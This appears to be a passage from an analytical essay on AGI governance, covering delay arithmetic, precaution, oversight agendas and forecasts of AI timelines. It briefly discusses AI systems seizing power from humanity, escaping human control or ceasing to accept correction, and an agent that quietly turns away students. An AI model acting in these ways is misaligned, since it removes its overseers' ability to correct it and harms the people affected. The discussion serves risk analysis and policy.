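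The danger of losing control to the final model would be about 57 times a proposed monthly limit, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about three months, and the whole reduction about 17 months. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the reduction would take 34 months, and the company couldn't meet both the limit and the deadline. To meet both, the research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed, and somewhat more in any workable plan, because the company also has to develop the model.

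Delaying development greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe if safety research is productive enough. Gan considers a plan in which the company does only safety research at first and then develops its models at the original pace, with spare computing power still going to safety. Even at the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan also points out that a pause stops the danger of training stronger models but not the danger from models already in use.

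Someone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what people will find out during it. A two-year delay might be well worthwhile if people used it to develop tests that an AI system can't recognise, or to train hydrologists to find flaws in its plans, but it would be worth much less if everyone simply waited.

### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle favours caution even when nobody can do these calculations. Under the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone sensible measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show it is safe.

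The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, since inaction can cause serious harm too. If delaying an AGI would leave diseases uncured, the principle seems to rule out both building it and waiting. Another rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, that option is never to build, but the rule would give the same answer if the chance of a bad AGI were one in a million and the expected value of building were almost 10. Defenders can avoid this result by applying the principle only to irreversible catastrophes for which there is credible evidence. People would then have to agree on what counts as credible evidence about a system that doesn't exist.

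The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise more practical objections in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but want stronger reasons for a restriction when it targets harms that haven't happened, burdens companies that didn't cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it might help criminals, and that encryption later made online banking possible.

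Kapoor and Narayanan also think such restrictions would soon fail. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals find weaknesses in their software, and could require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who is ordering it.

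Resilience depends on having time to recover and learn, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", because companies first have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If they are right, society will face thousands of small decisions about AI instead of one enormous one, and it can correct most of its mistakes, much as Collingridge advised. Lazar replies that AI companies already supply the software that much of the economy runs on, so powerful systems might spread overnight in some fields. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

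Before any hospital or ministry has bought an AI company's newest model, the company can use it to develop the next one. Slow adoption could therefore give a water ministry years to learn from other people's mistakes, while the decision about whether to build an AGI came quickly. Resilience is also harder to achieve against an AGI than against a computer virus, because people can recover from a disaster only if they keep enough control to respond, and they might lose that control to an AGI.

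Decisions about AGI include what kind to build as well as whether to build one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a system superior to people at virtually all intellectual work is dangerous whether or not it shares its makers' goals. If its goals differ from theirs, it may take power from humanity, and if it reliably does what they want, they may use it to take power from everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that many current methods for making AI obedient plausibly increase the danger of misuse. If engineers used a delay only to learn how to make an AGI obey, the overall risk might therefore stay much the same, unless governments used the time to decide who may give it orders.

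### Problems to leave for later

People don't have to solve every problem in advance, because a trustworthy AGI could help with some of them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that work on a problem is needed now if the problem will arise before AI can help with it, or if the best opportunity to solve it will have passed by then. They suggest that work is also worth doing now if it would make AI's help arrive sooner, improve the help or give more people access to it.

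Searching by hand for new drugs can mostly wait, because AI may soon do it much better. But the work of preventing a small group from seizing power can't be left until superintelligence exists, because the group could use much less capable AI. A group that succeeded would also control the superintelligence that might otherwise have helped to remove it.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if they develop superintelligence first. Most countries would prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. If the value to a country grows with the square root of its share, for instance, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

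By this test, the ministry could leave the design of its future pipes and pumps to later AI. It should decide much sooner who may order people to leave their homes, because laws take years to pass and an AGI might propose the reservoir plan in its first month. It should also start training staff now, because faster technological progress doesn't help people learn hydrology faster.

Applying the test requires guessing which problems will come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that most of the relevant technologies may be ones nobody has imagined yet, so they favour preparations that would help with many problems, such as better advice for politicians. The test also assumes that the later AI is aligned, meaning it tries to do what people want. A problem can safely wait for an AGI's help only if people will then have good enough reason to trust the AGI.

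### What an overseer has to foresee

People may be able to set rules for an AGI in advance even though they can't predict a more capable agent's particular actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the overseer of an AI agent has to guard against the kinds of harm that fall within their role, and doesn't need to predict particular actions to do so. A driver likewise has a duty to guard against collisions without knowing which car will pull out or when.

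The overseer does this by writing a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask a person. Afterwards the overseer reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda.

Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. Each refusal of a meeting seems reasonable, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern but could not have seen it in any single decision. Once she notices it, she can add a rule about students.

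If the agent causes harm that she could not have foreseen, she may not deserve blame, but Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the people affected an explanation. She could have taken precautions against that kind of harm, even if she could not have prevented this particular case. On this view, the minister who moved the villagers must answer to them for the arsenic in their wells, because contaminated water is an obvious danger of any new settlement, even though nobody could have foreseen the chemistry.

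This requires much less human foresight than step 1 seems to. The ministry can list flooded homes, poisoned wells and misled officials as harms to guard against, even though it can't predict what its AGI will recommend in year twelve. It can also require the AGI to stop and ask before relocating anyone or letting a reservoir fall below a certain level.

It is difficult to choose how broadly to describe the harm. A rule against poisonous or flammable gases would have allowed CFCs. A rule against "harm to human health" would have covered damage to the ozone layer, but would not have required anyone to measure the upper atmosphere. A broader description is less likely to leave something out, but it gives an overseer less guidance on what to check. In Conitzer's example, the ants could have forbidden humans to harm ants but could not have written a rule about anteater farms.

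Baum and colleagues set three requirements for any system that people oversee in this way. The overseer must be able to express the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions, compare what the agent did with those reasons, and make changes that take effect in time. An agent that produces a million written justifications fails if no person can read them. They conclude that people should postpone using high-risk agents, rather than relax the requirements, when current technology can't meet them. They also warn that a well-documented agenda can give an illusion of control, because inspections can satisfy a regulator without changing anything.

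These requirements would give the ministry a reason to refuse an AGI whose plans its staff couldn't assess, without having to predict a particular disaster. They help less with deciding whether to build one. Revising the agenda after each mistake works only if people survive the mistakes and the agent still accepts revisions. Baum and colleagues also limit their account of responsibility to a single human overseer, and leave institutions such as ministries for later work.

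### How much time there may be

All these preparations take time, and some forecasters think very little is left. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. All the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

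The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had hardly changed. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

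The change in November came mainly from METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. Simple extrapolations of several other trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

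A group that was so surprised within three months could easily be wrong again, in either direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised that figure to about 75%. But preparations that take years have to begin before anyone knows whether the forecast is right. The end of 2027 is about thirteen months away. A student who started a hydrology degree today would not have finished by then, and most treaties take longer than that to negotiate.

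The forecast also depends on how people respond to it. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. They also think China could probably steal the method for training one, so a single company that paused after building it might not gain much time. The forecast assumed nobody would slow down, so it would not have been wrong if governments agreed to a pause and no such AI arrived in 2027. It would then be hard to tell whether the pause had prevented a disaster or only delayed a cure.
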